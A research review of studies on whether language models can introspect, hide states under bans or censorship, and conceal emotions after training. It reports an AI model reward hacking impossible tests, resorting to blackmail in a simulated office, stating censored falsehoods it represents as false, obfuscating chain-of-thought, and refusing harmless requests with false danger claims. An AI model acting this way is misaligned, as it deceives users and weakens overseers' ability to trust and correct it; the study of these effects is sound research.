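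Smaller models may not even detect that their computation has been altered. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computation of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. A linear probe could tell the runs apart with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model that Ferrara had fine-tuned for the task classified all 200 test runs correctly, including runs altered along directions absent from its training.

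Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the report. The results are consistent with such a readout failure, although the probe and the fine-tuned model had both learned from labelled examples that the ordinary models never saw. In Qwen2.5 7B, some information reached the output. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer dropped after an intervention (AUROC 0.647). A general disruption of the model's processing might also lower its confidence.

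### Does a model predict itself better than another model does?

Models rarely have to report injected vectors, so other researchers have tested a more ordinary kind of self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind of evidence. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did.

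This suggests privileged access, but it doesn't require self-observation. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether its answer to some question would begin with a vowel. The model can run much of the computation that would produce the answer and check the first letter. A different model would run a different computation and might get a different word. Singh and colleagues note that this kind of simulation could explain the advantage.

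Later tests have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's responses to changed prompts. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behaviour and then predicted how often they would show certain behaviours. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for predictions Claude Sonnet 4 made from the same records.

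*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for explanations. A model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when those other models were stronger. Some of the models could draw on their earlier written reasoning, but Gemma 3, which writes none, also showed the advantage. However, a model's explanations and answers come from the same parameters, so both may reflect the same habits and mistakes even if the model observes nothing about itself.

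In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

### Training a model to report

If a model has information about its internal states but can't express it in its output, training might help it do so. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma's activations in every trial, raised detection of injected concepts absent from the training by about 75 percentage points, without adding false positives. The vector seems to make Gemma report more assertively rather than give it a new way of detecting injections. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen-32B likewise showed signs of detection in its logits that its written answers mostly lacked.

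In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their features represent, how their activations affect one another, and which words in a prompt influenced an answer. They used results from existing interpretability methods as the reference answers. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Its own activations may simply be easier for it to process because they are already in a form its layers can use.

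*Introspection Adapters* (2026) applies the idea to behaviours learned in training. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They trained one add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, then trained it further to discourage invented reports.

These results show that models can learn to report some internal facts, but not that an ordinary assistant's reports about itself already draw on those facts. A model that can draw on an internal state when reporting it would also meet a precondition for lying about that state, and an ordinary model may not meet that precondition.

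### Reports of confidence, method and feeling

Confidence ratings come closest to meeting the criteria. Google DeepMind's swapping experiment with Gemma 3 27B showed that the rating is grounded in an internal state, at least partly by a route that doesn't pass through the text. The rating predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If the model's stored evaluation of its answer is too high, a rating that matches it is an honest mistake. A high rating despite a low stored evaluation would be a better candidate for dishonesty.

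Reports of method are less reliable. Claude's accounts of its addition and of its cosine calculation were inaccurate, and in the hint experiments many explanations left out a cause of the answer. Special training can improve such reports. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to factors in a decision. The models then reported the weights accurately, but they may have been recalling what they had learned in training rather than observing the decision as they made it. If a model gives a false account of its method, and there is no evidence that it represented the real cause when it wrote that account, confabulation is the more cautious interpretation.

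Nobody has an independent way to check whether a model's reports of feeling are accurate. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes as a substitute. They told eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to act happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning, and derived a probe direction from each contrast. Then they held 100 conversations with each model and asked it to rate each state from 0 to 9 after every reply. The probes may measure a tone of writing rather than anything like a feeling.

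The probe's output before the question explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, even in the combinations of model and state where output and ratings were positively and significantly related. Its output at the start of the answer explained 13.6%. The question had shifted the output by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far. A happiness rating is therefore weak evidence of the model's state before the question.

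Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations, so the ratings are partly grounded in the model's internal states. But they weren't specific. The rating was more closely related to the probe for the state being rated than to the probe for another state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and the ratings changed little when the question was about the user's feelings instead of the model's. Post-training may also teach models to deny having feelings, so a denial is no easier to interpret than a high rating.

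## What happens inside a model that is told not to say something?

A model that denies having feelings may only be following a rule about what it can say. Such rules are common. A company can forbid a topic in the prompt, and a developer can train a model to avoid one. If these rules block the words but don't change the underlying computation, they should widen the gap between what the model says and what it computes. Researchers have looked for this effect with banned concepts, secret words and politically sensitive questions.

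### Banning a concept

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and wrote eight tasks for each, such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each task had five versions: one gave no instruction about the concept, one asked the model to include it, one banned it by name, one banned it by description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and one banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

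The first experiment used linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to score how strongly its activations showed the concept, from 0 to 1. With activations averaged over all positions, the largest effect was in layer 1, where the score was 0.16 with no instruction, 0.79 when the model was told not to mention the concept, and 0.76 when it was asked to include it.

This is less surprising given that the ban contains the banned word. When the researchers read only the positions linked to the concept, the ban and the request both scored 0.80 at layer 0, before the model had computed anything, so the probe was detecting a word in the prompt. Bans that described the concept instead of naming it also raised the scores in Llama, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but descriptions also contain words that hint at the concept.

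The last position is more informative, because the concept can reach it only through attention. There, the ban raised the score from 0.39 to 0.67 in layer 3, but the effect faded in deeper layers. When the prompt asked for the concept, the score stayed high in the middle and later layers. Llama seems to process the banned concept early and then carry less of it towards the output.

The second experiment measured Llama's attention to the words for the concept. Overall, it was slightly lower under a ban than under a request, and about the same as under an unrelated ban. A few attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism, attended to those words more under the ban than under the request. The head that showed this most strongly, in layer 14, also attended to them more under the ban on the concept than under an unrelated ban. But that comparison had only seven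 pairs and covered about a thousand heads, so some would stand out by chance. The researchers didn't switch any heads off, so they can't say whether these heads help enforce the ban.

In the third experiment, they measured how close Llama's text came to the concept in meaning:

| Instruction | Similarity to the concept | Texts naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Include the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% |
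| Don't mention the concept | 0.284 | 0% |
| Don't mention it, by description | 0.282 | 0% |
| Don't mention something unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% |

The zeros probably don't mean perfect obedience, because the researchers excluded texts that broke a ban. For the direct ban, 375 of 408 texts remained. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% with no instruction.

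In matched comparisons, text written under the ban was 0.012 closer to the concept than text written without it, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.23). Ramnauth and Scassellati take this as a sign that the banned concept still influences the writing. But a ban on something unrelated brought the text closer still. Llama's writing was nearer to white bears when it was told to avoid flowers than when it was told to avoid white bears. Some of that difference may come from texts that named the concept, which were kept in the unrelated condition. Even so, having any ban in the prompt could explain the small shift.

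In most of the researchers' comparisons, a banned concept left a weaker trace than a requested one, so they don't claim to have found the full white bear effect.

### Keeping a secret word

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested more capable models by examining only their writing. A model was given a secret word, such as "violin", told not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A guesser, usually the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given secret word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment used 15 words and 420 comparisons for most models.

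No story contained its secret word, but many gave it away. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

| Model | Given the word, no secrecy instruction | Told not to reveal it | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 71% | 26% |
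| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

The secrecy instruction lowered the guesser's accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and made no difference for Opus. If forbidding a word made it more prominent, the instruction should have made the stories easier to match. The leak therefore comes from having the word in the prompt, and the instruction usually reduces it. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a model told only "Your word is 'violin'" may reasonably take the word as its topic.

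GPT-5.4 fell below 50%, so its stories tended to resemble the alternative word more than the secret one. A stronger instruction, to avoid every theme or image associated with the word, had this effect on almost all the models. When the secret word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off at speed. Anyone who knows about this tendency can reverse the guess and recover much of the signal. But the stronger instruction made the exact word harder to name. Given 20 tries, the guesser succeeded in 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 under the ordinary secrecy instruction.

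The leak also depends on how much freedom the model has. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Telling a model to focus on a decoy word moved some of the leak to the decoy. With Llama 4, the guesser's accuracy fell to 51% for the real secret and reached 71% for the decoy.

Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the white bear study, showed no detectable leak in this test, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 84%. The small effect on text in the white bear study may therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

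### Leaving values out of the reasoning

An instruction can also ban a kind of reason. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six frontier models 100 requests for practical help with something mildly questionable. Each request came in a plain version and in one that told the model to keep considerations of value out of its reasoning. All six models then acted as judges, without knowing who had written a response, and sorted the responses into five categories:

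- *Clean suppression*: the model complies and leaves values out.
- *Partial suppression*: some consideration of values remains.
- *Smuggled values*: the model complies but brings its values in anyway.
- *Refusal-override*: it rejects the framing and withholds what the user asked for.
- *Challenge and comply*: it does the task but openly objects to the instruction.

On the plain requests, Llama 3.3 70B rejected the framing 77% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 57% and Qwen3.7-Max 25%. With the instruction, all six models moved towards suppression. The suppression rate ranged from 65% of responses for Claude Opus 4.7 to 96% for Qwen. Only two models resisted more than once. Opus objected while complying in 17% of cases and refused in 8%, while GPT-5 objected while complying in 5% and refused in 16%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused once, and the other three never resisted.

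The judges agreed well on whether a model had resisted (κ = 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on the kind of compliance (κ = 0.41), so the split between clean, partial and smuggled compliance is unreliable.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only model whose written reasoning was available. The instruction removed the concern about values from its answers, but in 83 of 100 responses R1 still raised the concern in its reasoning, then set it aside as a condition of the task. The concern didn't appear in the reasoning for the other 17, and R1 never objected.

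Leaving out the concern isn't dishonest towards the person who asked for the omission, but it could mislead someone else. If a company puts the instruction in a hidden prompt, its customers may assume the model detected no problem because the answer mentions none.

### Refusal, omission and falsehood

Whether a limit on what a model may say misleads readers depends on what the model writes instead. With an *open refusal*, the reader knows that something is missing. In another of Jalal-Kamali's tests, GPT-5 answered the question but declined to share its reasoning in 99 of 100 cases. A *silent omission* gives no sign that anything is missing, so it misleads readers who assume the answer is complete. A *false statement* misleads anyone who believes it.

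Models developed in China provide examples of refusing, leaving out facts and stating falsehoods, because Chinese rules from 2023 require companies to restrict political content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. In one answer about internet censorship, a model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet according to law. In another answer, a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

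Some answers fall between these types. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and offered to help if they gave more context. The reply reads like a polite refusal, but it casts doubt on the fact that Wei is an activist.

Omissions are harder to count than refusals. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 produced an error message or a blank. For another 72, the written reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none, which never happened with 20 neutral topics. Some of the 72 may have been open refusals that didn't repeat the topic. A filter outside the model could also have changed some answers, because the researchers used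 DeepSeek's online service.

Open refusals may be giving way to slanted answers. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B refused one, Qwen3-8B refused four, and two Qwen3.5 models refused none. Another language model scored how far the answers slanted towards the Chinese government's position, and the average rose over the same generations from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5. The sample is small, but counting only refusals would make the newest models look the most open.

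### Do these models hold the facts they misstate?

A false answer may be due to ignorance. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text that models learn from. Fortune (2026) reports evidence that China's information controls also influence models built elsewhere. The model may simply have made up the claim about Liu Xiaobo because it knew little about him.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether two Qwen3 models had the facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They wrote 90 questions on these subjects and collected over 1,500 facts that good answers could include. They chose questions that the larger model tended to answer falsely but sometimes correctly.

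Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on general examples of honesty, it produced 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the additional facts must already have been in the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, so the honesty examples may have worked partly by weakening the censorship rather than by teaching honesty.

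The models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, both Qwen models judged it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics. The models did worse when asked directly whether their last answer had been inaccurate. The smaller one reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

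Judging an answer afterwards doesn't show what the model represented while writing it, but probes come closer. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on unrelated statements, and the probes still distinguished the truthful political answers from the false ones. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found the same in larger models, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest, though they tested only clearly true and clearly false answers.

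For some censored topics, there is good evidence that a model holds a fact and states something that contradicts it. Doing so meets part of the definition of strategic dishonesty. But these studies didn't vary what the model would gain from being believed, and a trained habit of giving the official answer would produce the same results.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Safety training also makes models refuse some requests, usually dangerous ones. Several studies have found that whether a model refuses a request does not always match whether it represents the request as harmful.

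*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies separate directions in a model's activations for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat a harmless request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions align more closely in some layers than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, they differ most in the late layers, and the general structure recurs in five model families.

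A model can therefore refuse a request that it doesn't represent as harmful. The refusal itself misleads nobody, but if it comes with the explanation that the request is dangerous, that explanation may be false.

A model can also give a harmful answer even when its activations indicate danger. In *SafeDepth* (2026), this was true of 62 of 200 harmful prompts, based on activations at layer 20. In two other examples, a probe identified the prompt as harmful at layer 16, but changing a single decision in a later layer still reversed the outcome. The researchers also transferred the internal state from a harmful request into a harmless one about software security. The model began with something like a refusal, then explained how developers could fix the weaknesses.

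### The output, the internal state or the link between them

Recognising a subject is similarly separate from deciding what to write about it when the topic is political. Frank's probes distinguished sensitive questions from neutral ones with 100% accuracy in all nine models, but with only 48 prompts, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did just as well. In a better test, Frank trained the probe on five sensitive topics and tried it on a sixth, and accuracy was between 94% and 100% in eight models.

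The models recognised the topics about equally well but answered very differently. Human reviewers classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda, while 88% of GLM-4-9B's were accurate. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up study, cautions that the models may represent sensitivity differently even though probes can detect it in each of them.

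The output can also change while the weights stay the same. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 of Frank's English questions with accurate history but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. It had the facts in both cases, and the language of the question affected whether it stated them.

Frank then tried to remove the direction for political sensitivity. Across three models, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. This result is weaker than Frank's claim that removal eliminates censorship in most models. In Qwen3-8B, the refusals disappeared, but only 1% of the answers were accurate, and the model wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. The rule and the knowledge may share a direction in that model. But Frank subtracted the direction at 2 to 20 times the strength needed to remove it, so some of the errors may come from damage to the model.

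Rules in the prompt and rules learned in training therefore seem to work differently. A ban in the prompt puts the concept into the model's internal state and usually makes the output avoid it. Training on political topics can leave the facts in place while changing when the model states them, which is a deliberate readout failure. It is less clear how much such training also changes the internal state, because these studies examined finished models. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training, whether the training targets a political topic or the expression of emotion.

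## Does training a model not to express something teach it to hide it?

Some chatbots express distress when a task goes badly. A developer can train this away by rewarding calmer replies, but the training might remove only the words and leave whatever produced them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, warn that training against emotional expression could have this result. Their warning combines three claims:

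- *Persistence*: the model's representation of the emotion survives the training.
- *Concealment*: the model learns to hide that representation, and doesn't merely learn a different tone.
- *Spread*: the habit of hiding grows into other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty.

As with censored topics, persistence alone would not make a model deceptive, because habit could explain the silence.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic give the warning in their paper's discussion section. They didn't train a model to suppress emotion, so they didn't test the warning. Their experiments do show that a model can represent an emotion, and that this representation can affect its behavior, without the emotion showing in the text.

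### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself. The researchers then recorded the model's activations on the stories and calculated

emotion vector = average activation on stories about the emotion − average over all emotions

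They also removed directions that accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams varied. As the dose became dangerous, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. The vectors also affect choices. Steering Claude with the "blissful" vector while it read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and steering with the "hostile" vector made it choose the activity less often.

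The "afraid" vector is active when a user or a character in a story is frightened, or when a reply expresses worry. It mostly follows whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so its activity doesn't mean that Claude is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether a model can feel anything.

They also looked for an emotion that lasts through a whole conversation, whether or not the speaker shows it. They trained a probe on dialogues with 15 emotions. On new dialogues of the same kind, it identified hidden emotions with 76% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. They therefore found no lasting emotion for Claude to hide, although one could exist in a form their methods miss.

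### A representation of holding an emotion back

In another experiment, the researchers used dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but displays another. For example, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion, but chats calmly about it with a colleague. The dialogues paired each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion, with 100 dialogues per pair. The researchers averaged the activations over the speaker's lines to get a vector for each hidden emotion.

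These vectors seem to represent a speaker not showing an emotion that the situation suggests, rather than the hidden emotion itself, so the researchers call them *emotion deflection* vectors. They tested the vectors on a scene in which a friend offers help to David, whose grandmother has just died. Without steering, David replied, "I just feel so lost without her." Steering towards the hidden-sadness vector made him say, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." Steering away from the ordinary "sad" vector made him say that he was excited.

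When users insulted Claude and it replied calmly, the anger-deflection vector was active but the ordinary "angry" vector was not, which is evidence against interpreting the replies as suppressed anger. Steering with deflection vectors also had little or no effect on how often Claude resorted to blackmail in a simulated office, whereas steering with the ordinary "desperate" vector raised the rate in one scenario from 22% to 72%. If the deflection vectors carried the emotion itself, they would probably have had a larger effect. They are also active on some very friendly prompts, which the researchers can't explain.

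Still, the finding makes concealment more plausible. Claude already has a representation of someone holding back an emotion, and training for composure could teach it to apply that representation to itself. Researchers could test this by measuring the deflection vectors before and after such training.

### Darker activations and darker answers after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after its ordinary post-training, measuring the same emotion vectors in both versions just before each reply. The trained version had higher activity for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad", and lower activity for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". Psychologists would call this a shift towards low *arousal*, or less intense emotions. The shift was similar for neutral and upsetting questions (r = 0.90).

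If post-training had taught Claude to mask these states, its answers should have stayed cheerful while the vectors for gloomy emotions became more active. In the published examples, the answers changed too. When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the pretrained version said it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the trained version wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

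This is only weak evidence against the warning. Post-training changes many things at once, there are few examples, and the researchers report no specific penalty for expressing emotion. The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions of the model, although earlier work on the model supports that assumption.

### Desperation without desperate words

The clearest case of an emotion vector affecting behaviour without affecting tone comes from programming tasks that Claude couldn't complete honestly. In one, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but the tests required the function to run impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so Claude could pass the tests with a formula that works only for such lists. Passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose is called *reward hacking*.

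The researchers steered Claude along the "desperate" vector in seven such tasks, measuring the strength of steering as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations. Claude used a hack about 5% of the time at a strength of −0.1 and about 70% of the time at +0.1. On the adding task, the rate was 0% at −0.05, 30% without steering and 100% at +0.05. Without steering, the vector became more active as Claude's attempts failed and less active once a hack had passed the tests.

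In the published transcript from the adding task, the text showed no clear sign of desperation. Claude discussed the failed test, noticed the pattern in the lists and explained its formula in an even tone. When the researchers instead steered away from "calm", hacking also increased, but Claude wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that desperate steering produced text without emotional markers only "in some cases".

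Someone who watched only for an agitated tone would have missed the vector's influence. But Claude wasn't hiding anything in the sense the warning describes. It made no false statement about its state, because nobody asked, and it described its shortcut openly. The researchers had also added the desperation themselves, so the calm text doesn't show that training had taught Claude to suppress it.

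### Training Gemma to stay calm

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) ran the most direct test of persistence. They gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high. After eight turns, more than 70% of the conversations with Gemma 3 27B had reached high frustration, and some of its replies had broken down into capital letters and rows of sad faces. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the rate was below 1%.

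Post-training seems to have made Gemma more likely to express high frustration. When given the neutral opening of a reply to continue, the post-trained version expressed high frustration in 6% of cases, compared with 2% for the base version. Post-training had the opposite effect on Qwen and OLMo, and neither showed high frustration in this test.

Soligo and colleagues made Gemma's replies calmer with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour one over the other. They got the calm replies from Gemma by adding reassurance to the prompts, such as telling it that it was naturally calm. They then removed the reassurance from the prompts and paired each calm reply with a frustrated one. Training on only 280 pairs cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but Gemma's replies also became calmer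 on factual questions and ordinary user requests. Training Gemma simply to imitate calm replies didn't work.

The researchers then asked whether they had removed the frustration or only its expression. They sorted about 1,200 words from Gemma's vocabulary into six basic emotions. At each layer, they converted the activations into a score for every word, as the model normally does only at the end, and compared it with the word's usual score:

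emotion score = average over the emotion's words of (score − usual score) ÷ standard deviation

They also subtracted the part of the change that unrelated words shared.

The original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 by the end of its first reply in one long, frustrated conversation. When the researchers ran the same text through the retrained model, its anger and sadness scores never rose above 0.2. Both models read identical words, so the difference can't simply reflect calmer text. Across 12 such conversations, retraining lowered the highest scores for negative emotions from about 1.5 to 0.5. In the original model, those scores were already raised before any emotion appeared in its writing.

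Soligo and colleagues also varied which of Gemma's 62 layers the training could change. Changing only the last 20 didn't reduce frustration much, while changing a few layers around the middle worked almost as well as changing all of them. This suggests that the training altered more than the final choice of words, since changing the last layers should have been enough for that.

These results are evidence against persistence in Gemma, but both measures have a weakness. A change in the middle layers could stop an emotion from affecting the output without removing the emotion. The emotion score depends on how strongly the activations favour emotional words, so it could miss a state that no longer favours those words but still affects the model's behaviour. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect reliably, since researchers have no independent record of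 them to compare with.

Gemma's capacity for distress survived the training. When the researchers gave the retrained model the start of a reply that was already close to a breakdown, 38% of its continuations still expressed high frustration. The training had made Gemma much less likely to begin such a reply, but not much better at recovering from one.

The calm replies weren't free of emotion either. One with a frustration rating of 0 includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." Gemma therefore learned to prefer steadier replies, not to deny having feelings. A developer who rewarded flat denials could get a different result. Soligo and colleagues also caution that a more capable model might stay angry at a user, for example, but learn not to show it. They suspect that Gemma couldn't manage its output this way, because its breakdowns were so incoherent.

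Even in people, we can't safely assume that a hidden feeling stays at full strength. Psychologists have long distinguished reappraisal, or thinking about a situation differently, from expressive suppression, or hiding the outward signs of an emotion. *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024) notes that the effects of suppression on what people feel are less clear than those of reappraisal. In an experiment described by PsyPost, suppression also reduced negative feelings, though less than reappraisal did. These findings are about people and don't show how a transformer behaves.

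### Are models hiding something when they deny experience?

Developers also train models to deny being conscious or having feelings. If models represented these denials as false, the denials would be closer to concealment than a calm tone is.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied this in Llama 3.3 70B in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told the model to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was conscious at that moment, and while it answered, they steered features they had identified as related to deception and role-play. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, much as a transcoder does for an MLP.

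When Berg and colleagues suppressed the model's role-play features, it said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials, compared with 16% when they amplified them. This surprised them, because a model that was only acting conscious should have made the claim more often with those features amplified. They suggest that the result, taken at face value, means the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

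The model was also more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when the deception features were suppressed (0.44) than when they were amplified (0.20). Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features concern honesty in general. But amplifying them may simply make answers worse, and a feature that affects answers about proverbs and health needn't play the same role in an answer about consciousness.

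The claims have several other possible explanations. One is that suppressing the features weakens a trained disclaimer without revealing any belief behind it. Berg and colleagues checked whether the same steering weakened other trained restrictions, such as those against violent or sexual content, and found little change. This rules out a general weakening of trained restrictions, but a disclaimer about consciousness could depend on different features from a refusal to write violent content.

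The model might also have been continuing in the style of the prompt. An instruction to attend to attention itself resembles a meditation exercise, and human writing about meditation often mentions awareness and presence. The model could imitate such writing without representing it as role-play, in which case the role-play features would have little effect on the imitation. Berg and colleagues accept that this remains possible. The prompt did matter, because steering produced no claims of experience when the opening prompt was about Roman history or consciousness as an idea, or when there was no opening prompt.

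The features' labels are another reason for doubt. One label describes instructions to keep up a role by "concealing artificial nature". Amplifying such a feature could make the model talk about being artificial, and some of the denials it gives under amplification do describe it as a machine that keeps up an illusion of awareness.

Even if the model represented its denial as a performance, it could be wrong about having experience. The experiment also doesn't show that training produced the effect, because Berg and colleagues didn't compare Llama with a version that had never learned to deny consciousness. They acknowledge that researchers would need base models to separate the effects of training from whatever the model represents about itself.

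*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how common such denials are in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. The models chose a creative writing task purely for their own enjoyment, carried it out, and then described what it had been like. At the first step, 11.4% of replies denied having preferences, and at the last, 18.0% contained a denial. The rate rose much more for some models, from 5% to 85% for GPT-5.1 and from 0% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

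DeTure treats these denials as false, since the models do choose one task over another when asked. But a model can reliably choose one option without having a preference in the sense it denies, just as a chess program reliably chooses moves. A model that plays along at first and later denies having feelings is inconsistent, but the inconsistency could come from different habits for creative writing and for questionnaires. The benchmark covers only the models' text, so it can't show whether anything inside them contradicts the denials.

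### Does concealment spread to other subjects?

DeTure goes further, arguing that nobody can trust a model's other self-reports once training has taught it to misreport its own states. The benchmark doesn't measure this, since its score counts only denials and hedges in the two self-reports. The argument rests on *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour much more widely. In the best-known case, which DeTure summarises, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with none before. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that concealment could spread through the same mechanism.

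The closest evidence about concealment comes from studies of how training affects written reasoning. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for misconduct visible in its written reasoning can make the reasoning look clean while the misconduct continues. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model only on its final outputs can also make its reasoning less revealing, and proposes changes that reduce the problem. Researchers later found, in a small open model, that the effect could carry over to tasks outside the training.

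These results show that a model that learns to leave something out in one setting can do the same in others, so it is realistic to worry about this spreading. But in those experiments the models left misconduct out of their reasoning, and the same kind of omission spread. That is quite different from a model learning not to complain about a puzzle and then lying about a medicine.

How far the effects of training extend to other situations may depend on how the model represents what it learned. Insecure code harms the person who asked for it, so training a model to write such code may strengthen its representation of a malicious character. Training a model to stay calm could strengthen its representation of someone hiding their feelings or of someone patient or professional, or it could teach the model only which phrases to avoid after a failed attempt. Only strengthening the representation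 of someone hiding their feelings would be likely to make the model more secretive elsewhere.

Soligo and colleagues' retrained Gemma did no worse than the original on TruthfulQA, so the training didn't make it more likely to repeat common falsehoods. This is only limited evidence, because TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model hides its reasons, mistakes or internal states.

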